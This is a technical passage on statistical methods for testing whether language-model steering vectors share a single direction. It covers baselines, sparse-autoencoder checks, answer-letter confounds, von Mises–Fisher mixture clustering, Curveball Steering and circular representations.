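Park and colleagues used random word pairs as a baseline. A researcher could build a similar baseline for steering by repeatedly drawing sets of 250 prompt pairs that have the same format but are unrelated to the behavior, and computing R̄ for each set.

If the order within each pair is random, these sets have no common direction, and the comparison resembles a noisier sign-flip test. A stricter comparison uses a consistent but irrelevant contrast, such as formal and informal wordings of the same question. Almost any consistent contrast probably gives some common direction. If sycophancy has an R̄ of 0.4 and formality has one of 0.5, the sycophancy pairs do share a direction, but no more strongly than pairs from an irrelevant contrast.

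### Models with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper reviews evidence that many methods for interpreting neural networks also give plausible results on networks with random weights. Its remedy is to run the same analysis on many random copies of a model and count how often they do as well as the trained one. It tried this on linear probes for three tasks, with 100 random copies for each:

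- **Sentiment.** Probes predicted whether 1,000 film reviews were positive from the average activation in each layer of BERT. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies.
- **Parts of speech.** Probes labeled the words in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers significantly beat the random copies, by much less than they beat guessing.
- **Geography.** Probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The random copies kept the trained token embeddings, which already accounted for about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. This fell to about 38% by the last layer of the random copies, while the trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings.

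These experiments measured probe accuracy, but the design would also work for R̄. The researcher would run the same prompt pairs through random copies and compute R̄ in each. Twenty copies can give a p-value as low as 1/21, or 0.048. Keeping the trained token embeddings shows what the later layers add, while randomizing everything shows what training adds overall. *Dead Salmons* also suggests rotating the activations at random, but a rotation leaves R̄ unchanged, so it can't be used here.

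A model that fails this comparison may still use the information, because its trained layers could act on a distinction that a random network only passes along from the input.

### Do steering vectors match known features?

Another comparison uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations into sums of learned directions called features. Researchers label each feature by the text that activates it. If a steering vector encodes a concept, the feature for that concept should be prominent when the autoencoder breaks down the vector.

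In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, a 2026 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Shukla tested this on 950 concepts from *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark, and CryptoBench, which covers security. Shukla used four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model. In all 20 combinations of method and layer, the concept's feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which would be about four of the 950 concepts. This rate was not significantly better than chance.

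Some methods produced vectors that seemed to match the autoencoder's features, but the matching features were mostly for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed behavior the most, but they were almost at right angles to the features for their concepts.

The negative result depends on the autoencoder having a feature for each concept, on that feature's label being correct, and on the concept not being split among many features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. On synthetic data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs accounted for 77–89% of the variance, but the average cosine between a true feature and its closest match was only 0.31–0.50.

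Shukla's test also assumes that an autoencoder can accurately decompose a steering vector. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) argues that applying autoencoders directly to steering vectors gives misleading results. Autoencoders learn from activations, which steering vectors don't resemble. A steering vector can also have a meaningful negative component along a feature, which an autoencoder that allows only positive amounts of each feature can't represent. Shukla's result is therefore stronger evidence against identifying steering vectors with labeled features than against the claim that behaviors have a single direction.

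### Concentration from the answer token

Every comparison so far can give a positive result because of the answer format rather than the behavior. Suppose A is always the answer that shows the behavior. Each difference then contains the same vector, the activation for A minus the activation for B. If this vector is as long as the rest of the difference, and the rest is noise, R̄ is about 0.71 even if the behavior contributes nothing. A sign-flip test and a shuffled-label test would both reject their null hypotheses.

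Assigning the letters by coin toss helps, especially with the sign-flip test. In the earlier example, a split of 134 to 116 between the letters was enough for the Rayleigh test to reject uniformity overwhelmingly. The sign-flip test gives a p-value of about 0.28 for the same split, because coin tosses often produce an imbalance that large.

Balancing the letters does not always remove their effect on steering. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) randomized the letters in 40 datasets. Steering still worked better when the intended answer had a particular letter, which was A for some behaviors and B for others.

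Concentration can also arise because the model favors one answer over another. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes two "correct minus wrong" vectors, each from 80 questions. One uses questions where the model favored the correct answer, and the other uses questions where it favored a wrong one. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions when projected onto the data's two main axes of variation. In a separate analysis, the differences agreed more when the model's preference was stronger. A high R̄ for correctness could therefore partly reflect which answers the model assigns high probability.

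*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* describes a similar case in which researchers could steer a model's judgments of arithmetic toward the truth. A probe on the activations they had changed recovered the model's prediction perfectly but predicted the truth no better than chance.

Several controls can help to separate the behavior from these other contrasts:

- **Split by letter.** If behavior and letter simply add, the mean difference is b + l when A shows the behavior and b − l when B does. Half the sum of the two means is the behavior's part, *b*, and half their difference is the letter's part, *l*.
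- **Remove the label direction.** *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) suggests removing the directions that the model uses to output the labels. This may miss other directions that encode the letter in the middle layers.
- **Change the format.** *Causality ≠ Invariance* found that vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when they came from multiple-choice and open-ended prompts. Averaging cosines only between differences from different formats measures what the formats share.
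- **Split by preference.** Researchers can compute R̄ separately for questions where the model prefers each answer. Yu and colleagues average the preference over different answer orders, so that position matters less.
- **Steer on unrelated questions.** *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) added its concept vectors while a model answered unrelated yes-or-no questions, to check whether they simply made it say yes. They did not.

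### Can a test establish that a representation is linear?

Lee and colleagues object that a statistical test can reject a null hypothesis but can't establish that a representation is linear. They add that choosing the null hypothesis requires strong assumptions about what embeddings would look like without linear structure. Using sign flips or random weights partly addresses the second objection, because the comparison then comes from the data or the model instead of an assumed distribution.

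Researchers can respond to the main objection by reversing the null hypothesis in an equivalence test. They first choose a tolerance, and the null hypothesis is that the departure from the claim is larger than that. Rejecting it is evidence that the claim holds within the tolerance. This approach suits Lee and colleagues' definition of a linear representation, which already includes an error tolerance, ε.

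For example, suppose the claim is that a linear probe reads a behavior with at most 10% error. The researcher fits the probe on one dataset and tests it on 250 new examples. If the probe makes 15 errors, the p-value against an error rate of 10% or more is about 0.02, which supports the claim. If it makes 20 errors, the observed rate is 8%, but the p-value is 0.17, so the claim remains unproven.

Equivalence tests are also the right way to argue that a confound is negligible. Suppose a researcher wants to show that the average cosine with a steering vector made from other data differs by less than 0.05 between examples where A shows the behavior and examples where B does. An equivalence test at the 5% level requires the whole 90% confidence interval for this difference to lie between −0.05 and 0.05.

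| Observed gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Within the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.030 | −0.03 to 0.07 | No | Not established |
| 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.00 to 0.04 | No | Yes |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.01 to 0.03 | Yes | Yes |

The researcher has to set the tolerance before seeing the results, because any claim would pass with a wide enough tolerance. Even if the claim passes, an accurate readout does not establish that the model uses the information.

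### Testing many layers and token positions

Researchers often look for a direction in every layer and at several token positions. Searching 32 layers and ten positions requires 320 tests, and about 16 of them would reject at the 5% level even if every null hypothesis were true. *Dead Salmons* demonstrates this with a BERT model whose weights were random. Some correlations between the principal components of its layers and the sentiment of 300 film reviews had p-values below 0.05.

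The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of tests. For 320 tests, this gives 0.05/320, or 0.00016. A sign-flip test needs at least 6,399 draws to produce a p-value that small. Luo and colleagues first used 100 draws for three comparisons, which made their smallest possible corrected p-value 3/101, or 0.03. Their cutoff was 0.01, so they increased the number of draws to 320.

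Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when tests are strongly correlated, as *More Efficient Exact Group-Invariance Testing* (2022) notes. Neighboring layers have similar activations, so their tests probably are. A sign-flip test can take this into account:

1. Draw one set of random signs and apply it at every layer and position.
2. Compute R̄ at each, then subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation of the flipped values there.
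3. Record the largest result, and repeat many times.
4. Standardize the original R̄ values in the same way, and compare each with the recorded maxima.

Using the same signs everywhere preserves the correlations between layers. R̄ varies more by chance in layers with a low effective dimension, and standardizing keeps those layers from dominating the maximum.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses the largest result in this way to find autoencoder features that are more active on one group of inputs than on another. With the real labels, the largest difference was 31.55. Over 200 shuffles of the labels, the largest difference in each shuffle averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55. The test used raw differences because standardizing them by the variation within each shuffle had inflated the results for random labels.

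Another solution is to choose the layer on separate data and then run a single test. Eftekharizadeh used one part of the data to choose where to intervene, and fixed that choice before looking at the effects of any intervention. Choosing the layer where steering works best and then testing R̄ on the same examples does not solve the problem.

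## How can several directions be told apart from one noisy direction?

A sign-flip test can support the claim that activation differences share a common direction, but it leaves open how the differences lie around that direction. Three constructed populations of unit differences in 4,096 dimensions, all with ρ = 0.5, show how much these arrangements can vary:

- **One noisy direction.** The differences follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution with κ ≈ 2,730.
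- **Four directions.** The differences form four tight clusters of equal size, each at right angles to the others. The average of four such directions has length 0.5.
- **Two opposite directions.** Three quarters of the differences point along a direction *v* and a quarter along −*v*, so their average has length 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Swapping the labels in a quarter of the pairs would turn a single tight cluster into this population.

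### What the cosines reveal

| Population | Cosines with the mean direction | Cosines between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One noisy direction | Nearly all from 0.48 to 0.52 | Nearly all from 0.22 to 0.28 |
| Four directions | All near 0.5 | A quarter near 1, the rest near 0 |
| Two opposite directions | Three quarters near 1, a quarter near −1 | 62.5% near 1, 37.5% near −1 |

A histogram of cosines with the mean direction reveals the opposite clusters, but it can't distinguish four directions from one noisy direction. Clusters of unequal size would produce several peaks, because the mean lies closer to the larger clusters. The distribution of pairwise cosines distinguishes all three populations, even though the average pairwise cosine is 0.25 in each.

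Researchers sometimes check a steering vector by making it twice, from different examples. This check can't separate the populations either. Suppose each vector is the mean of *m* unit differences. The two means then have an expected dot product of ρ² and an expected squared length of ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/m, so their cosine is about

ρ² / (ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/m)

With *m* = 125 and ρ = 0.5, the cosine is 0.25/0.256, or 0.98, whether the differences come from one noisy direction or from four. For the opposite clusters it is even closer to 1, because both means lie on the same axis. A stable steering vector is therefore evidence that ρ is well above zero, but not that there is a single direction.

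The distinction would be less clear in real data. If the noise around a single direction had an effective dimension of 50, the pairwise cosines would have a standard deviation of about 0.11 and spread from roughly 0.04 to 0.46. Clusters may also be loose. If the differences in each of the four clusters had a mean resultant length of only 0.3, pairs from the same cluster would have an average cosine of 0.09, and the noise would hide the gap between that and the average of 0 for pairs from different clusters.

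### Why one direction can look scattered

Low concentration often suggests that a behavior has no single direction, but a simple model produces it with exactly one. Suppose every activation difference is the same displacement *s* plus random noise:

Δᵢ = s + εᵢ

If the noise has standard deviation σ in every coordinate, its squared length is about dσ², and

ρ ≈ ‖s‖ / √(‖s‖² + dσ²)

When ρ = 0.5, dσ² is 3‖s‖², so the noise in each difference is 1.7 times as long as the displacement. But this noise is spread over 4,096 dimensions, so its standard deviation along any one direction, including *s*, is only √3/64 of ‖s‖, or 2.7%. Every difference is therefore about 60 degrees from *s*, but the component along *s* is almost the same in all of them.

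Averaging removes most of the noise. With 250 differences, the steering vector is only about 6 degrees from *s*, and even at ρ = 0.2 it is only about 17 degrees away. A low ρ may mean only that the pairs differ in many incidental ways, such as the wording of the two answers.

The displacement could also vary in strength:

Δᵢ = aᵢs + εᵢ

With the same noise, a difference has a cosine with *s* of 0.28 when aᵢ = 0.5 and 0.65 when aᵢ = 1.5. A single direction can therefore produce cosines that vary far more than the von Mises–Fisher distribution predicts.

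If there is only one noisy direction, the noise should have no structure. This can be checked by subtracting each unit difference's component along the mean direction and comparing the remainders. With one noisy direction, the remainders of different examples are nearly at right angles to each other, whereas with four directions, they have a cosine of 1 within a cluster and −1/3 between clusters. Principal component analysis after subtracting the mean shows the same structure. In the four-direction population, three axes each account for a quarter of the squared length, while in a sample of 250 from the noisy population, no axis accounts for more than about 0.5%.

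Real noise is rarely equal in every direction. Braun found that activations for behaviors that steer poorly vary a lot along the steering vector, although subtracting one paired answer's activations from the other's cancels the variation they share. An axis with a large share of the squared length could therefore reflect either separate clusters or uneven noise. The distribution of the differences along that axis helps tell these apart, since well-separated clusters leave gaps.

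### Fitting a mixture of von Mises–Fisher distributions

A mixture model replaces inspection of histograms with an explicit description of the clusters. It treats each unit difference as a draw from one of *k* von Mises–Fisher distributions:

f(u) = Σₕ αₕ C_d(κₕ) exp(κₕ μₕ·u), h = 1, …, k

The weight αₕ is the share of differences that belong to cluster *h*, and the weights add up to 1. If the researcher knew which cluster each difference came from, they could estimate each μₕ and κₕ as for a single distribution. Since they don't, Banerjee and colleagues use expectation–maximization, an algorithm that alternates between guessing the memberships and updating the clusters:

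1. Choose starting values for the weights, directions and concentrations.
2. Compute the probability that difference *i* belongs to cluster *h*, given the current values:

   pᵢₕ = αₕ fₕ(uᵢ) / Σₗ αₗ fₗ(uᵢ)

   where fₕ is the density of cluster *h*.
3. Set each weight to the average membership, αₕ = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢₕ.
4. Add up the differences, weighted by membership, to get rₕ = Σᵢ pᵢₕuᵢ. The new direction is μₕ = rₕ/‖rₕ‖.
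5. Compute the cluster's own mean resultant length, R̄ₕ = ‖rₕ‖/(nαₕ), and convert it to κₕ with the approximation for a single distribution.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the values stop changing.

With exact updates, the likelihood never falls between rounds. But the algorithm can stop at a local maximum, so researchers usually run it from several starting points. Banerjee and colleagues started every κ at 10, with all the directions close to the overall mean. The memberships stayed almost even for several rounds, then settled abruptly near 0 or 1.

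Memberships near 0 or 1 are weak evidence that the clusters are real, because high dimensions produce them almost automatically. If two clusters have equal weights and a κ of 2,730, a cosine only 0.01 higher with one center than with the other gives a difference odds of about e²⁷, or hundreds of billions to one, of belonging to the closer cluster. The model computes these odds on the assumption that both clusters exist.

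The method can succeed with far fewer observations than dimensions. Banerjee and colleagues applied it to 300 documents, with 100 each from medicine, information retrieval and aeronautics, represented as unit vectors in 5,471 dimensions. It grouped 297 correctly. Spherical k-means, which assigns each vector to the center with the highest cosine, did little better than chance from the same starting points. However, the three collections were known to be well separated, and the researchers gave the algorithm the correct number of groups.

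### How many clusters?

Adding a cluster nearly always raises the likelihood, so a researcher needs a rule for when the improvement is large enough. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts a penalty for every parameter and prefers the model with the highest value of

ln L − (p/2) ln n

where *L* is the maximized likelihood and *p* the number of parameters. Each extra cluster adds *d* − 1 parameters for its direction, one for its concentration and one for its weight, which makes *d* + 1. With *d* = 4,096 and *n* = 250, the log-likelihood must rise by (4,097/2) × ln 250, or about 11,300, to justify one more cluster. By contrast, the worked example in R Documentation's *bic_vmf_mix {DirStats}*, a software page for choosing among these mixtures, has 300 vectors in three dimensions. There an extra cluster needs a gain of only 11.4.

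A demand of 11,300 sounds prohibitive, but likelihoods also change by thousands in high dimensions. Fitting one cluster to *n* unit vectors raises the log-likelihood above that of the uniform distribution by roughly

−(nd/2) ln(1 − R̄²)

Applying this to each part of a sample shows how much a second cluster improves the fit when the data come from one noisy direction with ρ = 0.5.

| Examples in the false second cluster | Gain in log-likelihood |
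|---|---|
| A random half of the sample | About 1,900 |
| Two examples chosen at random | About 2,800 |
| One example | Unlimited |

Apart from the one-example cluster, these gains are far below 11,300, so BIC would correctly select one cluster. However, it would also miss some real clusters. By the same approximation, BIC selects two equal clusters in a population with ρ = 0.5 only if their mean directions are at least 26 degrees apart. The usual justification for BIC also assumes many observations per parameter, but here each cluster has 16 parameters per observation.

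### One-point clusters

The gain is unlimited because the likelihood of a mixture with two or more clusters has no maximum, which Ng (2020) proves for any dataset in *Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Mixture of von Mises-Fisher Distributions*. If one cluster is centered on a single observation and its κ grows without limit, the density at that observation goes to infinity, while another cluster keeps the density at all the other observations above zero.

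In practice the algorithm often stops at a sensible solution before it gets there, but it still needs a safeguard. Banerjee and colleagues capped κ at 10,000. The right cap depends on the dimension. In 4,096 dimensions, a κ of 10,000 corresponds to a mean resultant length of only 0.82, so that cap would distort the fit of any tighter cluster.

Ng instead subtracts a penalty that grows with each κ, such as κ/n. If the number of clusters is known, the penalized estimates converge to the true values as the sample grows. Ng's simulations covered only two to four dimensions, and that penalty would be weak in thousands of dimensions. With *n* = 250 and *d* = 4,096, a one-point cluster would raise the penalized log-likelihood by about 9,300, more than any of the finite gains in the table.

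Requiring all clusters to have the same κ is simpler. A one-point cluster then can't become infinitely tight unless the others do too, and its gain falls to about 1,400. The software described in *movMF* (Hornik and Grün, 2014) can impose this kind of constraint. But real clusters may differ in tightness, and a shared κ can lead the algorithm to split the loosest one.

### Elongated clusters

Von Mises–Fisher clusters are round, so if the real differences form one long, thin cluster, two round clusters placed end to end fit it better than one. The mixture then yields two directions even though the variation is continuous.

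Slight elongation can make BIC split a single cluster in two. Suppose a cluster has ρ = 0.5 and noise that is even in all directions except one. If that direction holds just over 2% of the squared length, splitting the cluster in the middle raises the likelihood enough to pass BIC. Variation in activations is often much more uneven than that, so elongation is probably a more common source of false clusters in steering data than one-point clusters.

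Banerjee and colleagues saw a large group split in a related experiment. They took 200 aeronautics documents and 100 from each of the other two collections, and set the algorithm to find three clusters. It divided the aeronautics documents between two clusters and put most of the other documents in the third. When they set it to find four, it separated all three subjects but still split the aeronautics documents into two clusters of nearly equal size.

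More flexible distributions allow elongated clusters, but in d dimensions some need about d² parameters per cluster, which is millions when d is 4,096. Banerjee and colleagues note that one of them, the Kent distribution, can be difficult to fit in more than three dimensions.

Ng points out that a mixture with enough round clusters can approximate any continuous distribution on the sphere. A better fit with several clusters is therefore weak evidence for several separate directions, because a behavior that varied continuously over a plane or an arc would also need more than one cluster.

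### Safer ways to choose

Several techniques reduce these errors, though none handles all of them:

- **Held-out likelihood.** The researcher fits the mixture to some examples and computes the likelihood of others. A one-point cluster gains nothing, because no new example lands on its center, and splitting pure noise lowers the likelihood of new examples. The held-out examples should come from different templates, or the mixture will get credit for learning the templates. Elongated clusters remain a problem, because two round clusters really do predict them better than one.
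- **Fewer dimensions.** Projecting the differences onto 20 axes reduces BIC's demand from 11,300 to 58 per extra cluster. The axes should come from separate data. Principal components are a risky choice because they favor the directions with the most variation, which are the ones where a single cluster is most likely to be elongated.
- **Sparse directions.** *Mixture of von Mises-Fisher distribution with sparse prototypes* (2022) penalizes the sum of the absolute coordinates of each mean direction, which pushes many of them to zero. This suits documents, where each coordinate can stand for a word. It is less natural for activations, where a behavior may involve every coordinate a little.
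- **Simulation from a one-cluster fit.** The researcher fits a single cluster, draws many artificial samples of 250 from it, and fits both one and two clusters to each. If the real data gain more from the second cluster than 95% of the artificial samples do, one cluster is not enough.

The simulation seems the best of these, provided that the artificial cluster is as uneven as the real data. Otherwise, an elongated cluster will lead to a rejection even if there is only one direction. One way to match the unevenness is to draw Gaussian noise with a covariance estimated from other prompt pairs, add it to the steering vector, and scale the results to unit length. The fits to simulated data also need the same protection against one-point clusters as the fits to real data.

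### When the groups are known

Clustering is hard partly because the algorithm has to find the groups. Steering datasets often come with natural groups, such as templates, topics or answer letters, so a researcher can test directly whether two groups have the same mean direction.

Let ū₁ and ū₂ be the averages of the unit differences in the two groups. Noise makes both averages too long, which makes their cosine too small. Replacing their squared lengths with the average cosines between different examples in each group, c̄₁ and c̄₂, corrects for this:

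estimated cosine = ū₁·ū₂ / √(c̄₁c̄₂)

The corrected cosine is close to 1 for two samples from the same noisy direction, even if ρ is low. It is −0.5 for the two bundles that the answer letters produced in the earlier two-dimensional example. The estimate becomes unstable if either c̄ is close to zero.

A test can use the lengths of the sums. If S₁ and S₂ are the sums of the unit differences in the groups, then

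T = ‖S₁‖ + ‖S₂‖ − ‖S₁ + S₂‖

is zero when the sums point the same way and positive otherwise. Noise alone makes T positive, with a value of about 0.74 for an arbitrary split of 250 differences from the noisy population. The researcher can find out how large T would be by chance by shuffling the group labels many times. If the same questions appear in both groups, the shuffling should swap labels only within a question.

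The closest published case is *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026), which studied 46 image models and ten changes of concept, such as from two to three or from clean to dirty. Each concept appeared in several visually different groups. For numbers, the groups were handwritten digits, raised fingers, drawn dots and rendered spheres.

Images rarely come in matched pairs, so Sonthalia and colleagues paired each image of a two with an image of a three from the same group, choosing the pairing with the smallest total distance. Within each group, they averaged the cosine between each pair's difference and the mean of the other pairs' differences. Across groups, they averaged the cosine between the differences in one group and the mean direction of another. They then tested whether these cosines were higher than those of random image pairs.

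The cosines were significantly higher in 99.1% of 2,530 tests within groups, but in only 52.2% of 13,984 tests across groups. The across-group result depended heavily on the concept, with the change from dog to horse carrying over in 99.3% of tests and the change from dry to wet in only 18.3%. Models with stronger agreement within groups also tended to have stronger agreement across them.

These tests detect whether two groups share anything, which is much weaker than showing that they have the same direction. For the change from two to three in SigLIP, a model trained on images with captions, the mean direction for dots had a significant cosine of 0.17 with the differences for digits. But the digit differences had an average cosine of 0.65 with their own mean direction. Dividing 0.17 by 0.65 gives 0.26, which puts the two directions roughly 75 degrees apart. The same calculation gives about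 45 degrees for dots and spheres. The 52.2% figure therefore overstates how often a model uses one direction for a concept.

For language models, *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) uses a simpler version of the comparison. It averages over 100 questions to get a direction for each of five prompt pairs, then checks the cosines between these directions. If all the cosines are similar, the pairs agree. A pilot test selected only 6 of 60 combinations of model and concept as likely to benefit from leaving out outlying pairs, and leaving them out improved steering in 67% of matched comparisons. Competing directions seem to have been uncommon in that dataset, although five prompt pairs can reveal only large disagreements.

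### Clusters of activations

Some recent steering methods assume that one direction is not enough. *IDEEA* (2026) clusters the activations that show a concept and, separately, those that don't. It then matches the clusters one to one and subtracts their centers to get a steering direction for each pair. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) also matches clusters, but lets one cluster correspond partly to several others.

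Activations can form several clusters even when a behavior has only one direction. For example, questions about medicine and law may occupy distant parts of activation space, while sycophancy adds the same vector to both. Matching clusters can also create extra directions. If a method matches sycophantic answers about medicine with honest answers about law, subtracting the centers gives a vector that includes the difference between the two subjects. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* treats its cluster centers as anchor points for regions of the space, not as separate classes, so its use of several clusters is not a claim that the concept has several directions.

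### Curveball Steering

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim that a behavior has several steering directions. They argue that activation space is curved, so moving every activation along the same straight line pushes some away from where activations normally lie.

Raval and colleagues use a distortion ratio as evidence for curvature. They trained several variational autoencoders, networks that compress activations into a few coordinates and then reconstruct them. For 500 random pairs of activations per concept, they found the shortest path between the compressed points, measuring its length by how far the reconstructed activation moves. The distortion ratio is this length divided by the straight-line distance between the compressed points. For all four concepts they tested, many pairs had ratios well above 1, which they take as evidence against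 linear geometry.

The ratio depends on more than curvature, because its two distances use different scales. If the reconstruction were perfectly linear and tripled every length, all the shortest paths would be straight, but every ratio would be 3. The scale of the compressed coordinates comes largely from the autoencoder's training objective, so we have little reason to expect a ratio of 1 even in a flat space. A fairer test would divide by the straight-line distance between the reconstructed activations. Even a curved cloud of activations could have a single steering direction, if the behavior shifted the whole cloud by one vector.

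The steering method uses kernel principal component analysis, which applies a nonlinear map to the activations and finds the main axes of variation in the mapped space. Raval and colleagues used polynomial maps, usually of degree two or three, and kept 20 axes. They moved an activation along the line between the average positive and negative examples in the mapped space, then approximately mapped the result back to activation space. A straight step in the mapped space becomes a step in activation space whose direction and length depend on the starting activation.

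They compared this in two small models with ordinary steering, which uses the difference between the class means. The first four rows of the table give the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that shows the behavior. The other rows give the increase in the score that another language model assigned to written answers, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Behavior | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, linear |
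|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humor | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball did better than linear steering in 10 of the 16 comparisons and worse in five. Its advantage was clearest on multiple-choice questions, where it did better in seven of eight comparisons. On written answers, linear steering was better for three of the four traits in Llama, by a wide margin for humor and rudeness. Linear steering moved Phi's multiple-choice answers by less than three points on every behavior, although it changed Phi's written answers a great deal. This could mean that the four behaviors are not linear in Phi or that the linear baseline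 was poorly tuned for those questions.

The evidence for several directions comes from Llama's activations for corrigibility. Raval and colleagues took a small step of size ε along the steering direction ẑ in the mapped space, mapped the result back, and subtracted the original activation *a*:

u′ = φ⁻¹(φ(a) + εẑ) − a

The distribution of cosines between these displacements and the overall mean difference had more than one peak, and a two-dimensional plot showed separate clusters. Raval and colleagues conclude that different parts of the activation space need different steering directions.

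But the displacements come from the method's own map, which could have produced the clusters in two ways. One is reconstruction error. Twenty axes can't capture an activation completely, so mapping *a* forward and back without any step gives something different from *a*. When ε is very small, most of u′ is this error. The steering method adds the error back, but the displacement formula doesn't. Subtracting φ⁻¹(φ(a)) instead of *a* would remove the error.

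A nonlinear map can also make one direction look like several. For example, under the two-dimensional map φ(x, y) = (x, y + x²), a small step along the first mapped axis corresponds to a displacement in the direction (1, −2x) in the original space. If the activations form two clusters, at x = 1 and x = −1, the displacements point along (1, −2) and (1, 2), which are 127 degrees apart. Clusters of activations therefore produce clusters of displacements, even if the behavior itself is a single vector.

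In another analysis, which doesn't use the map, Raval and colleagues used k-means to cluster the activations for non-corrigible answers, then computed an ordinary steering vector for each cluster from the matching corrigible answers. These vectors differed substantially from the overall one and formed clusters of their own. This is better evidence, but the answer letters might explain it. The dataset shuffles which letter goes with the corrigible answer, and k-means could easily have separated the As from the Bs. The steering vectors would then include the letter's contribution with one sign in some clusters and the opposite sign in others.

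Linear steering beat Curveball on corrigibility in Llama despite the clusters, the only one of the eight multiple-choice comparisons it won. For the other three multiple-choice behaviors, Curveball tended to take longer steps for activations that were farther from their paired example, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.54. For corrigibility, it tended to take shorter steps for the farther activations, with a correlation of −0.42.

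The simplest check would be to compute the unit differences from the original pairs, separately for each answer letter, and test whether more than one cluster remains. Running the whole Curveball analysis on artificial activations where corrigibility always adds the same vector would show how much clustering the map creates by itself.

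## What if the concept fills a plane, a circle or a cone?

Activation differences can also vary continuously over a plane or a larger subspace instead of forming clusters. The behavior then has neither a single direction nor a natural list of separate directions.

### A circle has no average direction

Suppose a researcher wants a steering vector that moves a model's answer one day later in the week, and tries to get it by averaging the differences between consecutive days. If the model arranges the seven days evenly around a circle, these differences have the same length, and each is rotated about 51 degrees from the one before. They add up to zero because the last one leads back to Monday, so averaging them gives no steering vector even though the days are arranged regularly.

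If 250 unit differences are spaced evenly around a circle in 4,096 dimensions, R̄ is zero and the Rayleigh test does not reject uniformity. If the points fall at random around the circle, R̄ is close to its noise floor of 0.063, but the test rejects uniformity in about 35% of samples because the effective dimension is only 2. The Bingham test always rejects uniformity, because the average squared cosine between examples is about 0.5, compared with 1/4,096 under uniformity. This gives a standardized statistic of about 250,000, far above the cutoff.

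A mixture model describes the circle badly. Suppose half of each difference's squared length lies in the plane of the circle and the other half is noise spread evenly over the remaining dimensions. Under the earlier approximation for the log-likelihood, BIC would select about seven clusters, each covering a 51-degree arc. Rotating all seven arcs by 20 degrees would fit just as well, so the positions of their centers are arbitrary. With 1,000 differences, BIC would select about ten clusters for the same circle.

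Differences that fill several dimensions do not always cancel. If they cover a quarter of a circle evenly, ρ is 0.90. If they evenly fill the set of all positive combinations of five perpendicular directions, ρ is 0.84. Such differences would pass any test for a common direction, so a high R̄ doesn't rule out several dimensions. Principal component analysis would reveal the extra dimensions. In the five-dimensional example, subtracting the mean leaves four axes that each hold about 7% of the squared length.

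### When is a plane more than two directions?

A plane could hold two unrelated one-dimensional features, so finding that a concept occupies a plane does not show that the concept is two-dimensional. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to tell the difference in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, and much of the later research on curved representations in language models builds on their work.

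They define a feature as a function **f** that assigns a point in one or more dimensions to each input in some set. A feature is reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into two parts, *a* and *b*, that meet one of two conditions:

- **Separable.** The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example. A place has both, but they are separate facts.
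- **Mixture.** On some inputs *b* is zero and only *a* varies, so p(a, b) = w p(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p(a, b). Here *w* is between 0 and 1, δ(b) puts all its probability at b = 0, and the two terms cover regions that do not overlap. Breeds of dog might be an example, if each breed has its own axis and a text about one breed leaves the other axes at zero.

A feature that no rotation and shift can split in either way is irreducible. Real data never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to each of them. The separability index is

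S(**f**) = min I(a; b), over all rotations

where the mutual information I(a; b) is the amount that knowing one part reveals about the other. A low value means that the feature is nearly separable. The mixture index is

M_ε(**f**) = max over v and c of P( |v·**f** + c| < ε √E[(v·**f** + c)²] )

This measure is the largest share of the points that fits inside a thin band across the plane. A high value means that many points lie along one line, which suggests a mixture.

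To compute S for a two-dimensional cloud of points, they center and rescale the cloud, then rotate it to each of 1,000 angles. At each angle, they sort the points into a 40-by-40 grid and calculate the mutual information between the two axes. S is the lowest of these values. For M, they set ε to 0.1 and search for the best band by gradient descent. Because a count of points has no useful gradient, they start with a band with blurred edges and sharpen them over 10,000 steps.

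A round Gaussian cloud has S = 0 and M = 0.08, so it is separable but not a mixture. A thin, evenly filled circle has a large S, because knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other, and its M is only about 0.22.

Anyone applying these indices to steering data should keep the differences at their original lengths. Dividing each point in a round Gaussian cloud by its own length moves it onto a circle, so two independent features would look like one irreducible feature. Engels and colleagues avoid this by dividing every point by the same number.

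### Circles for days and months

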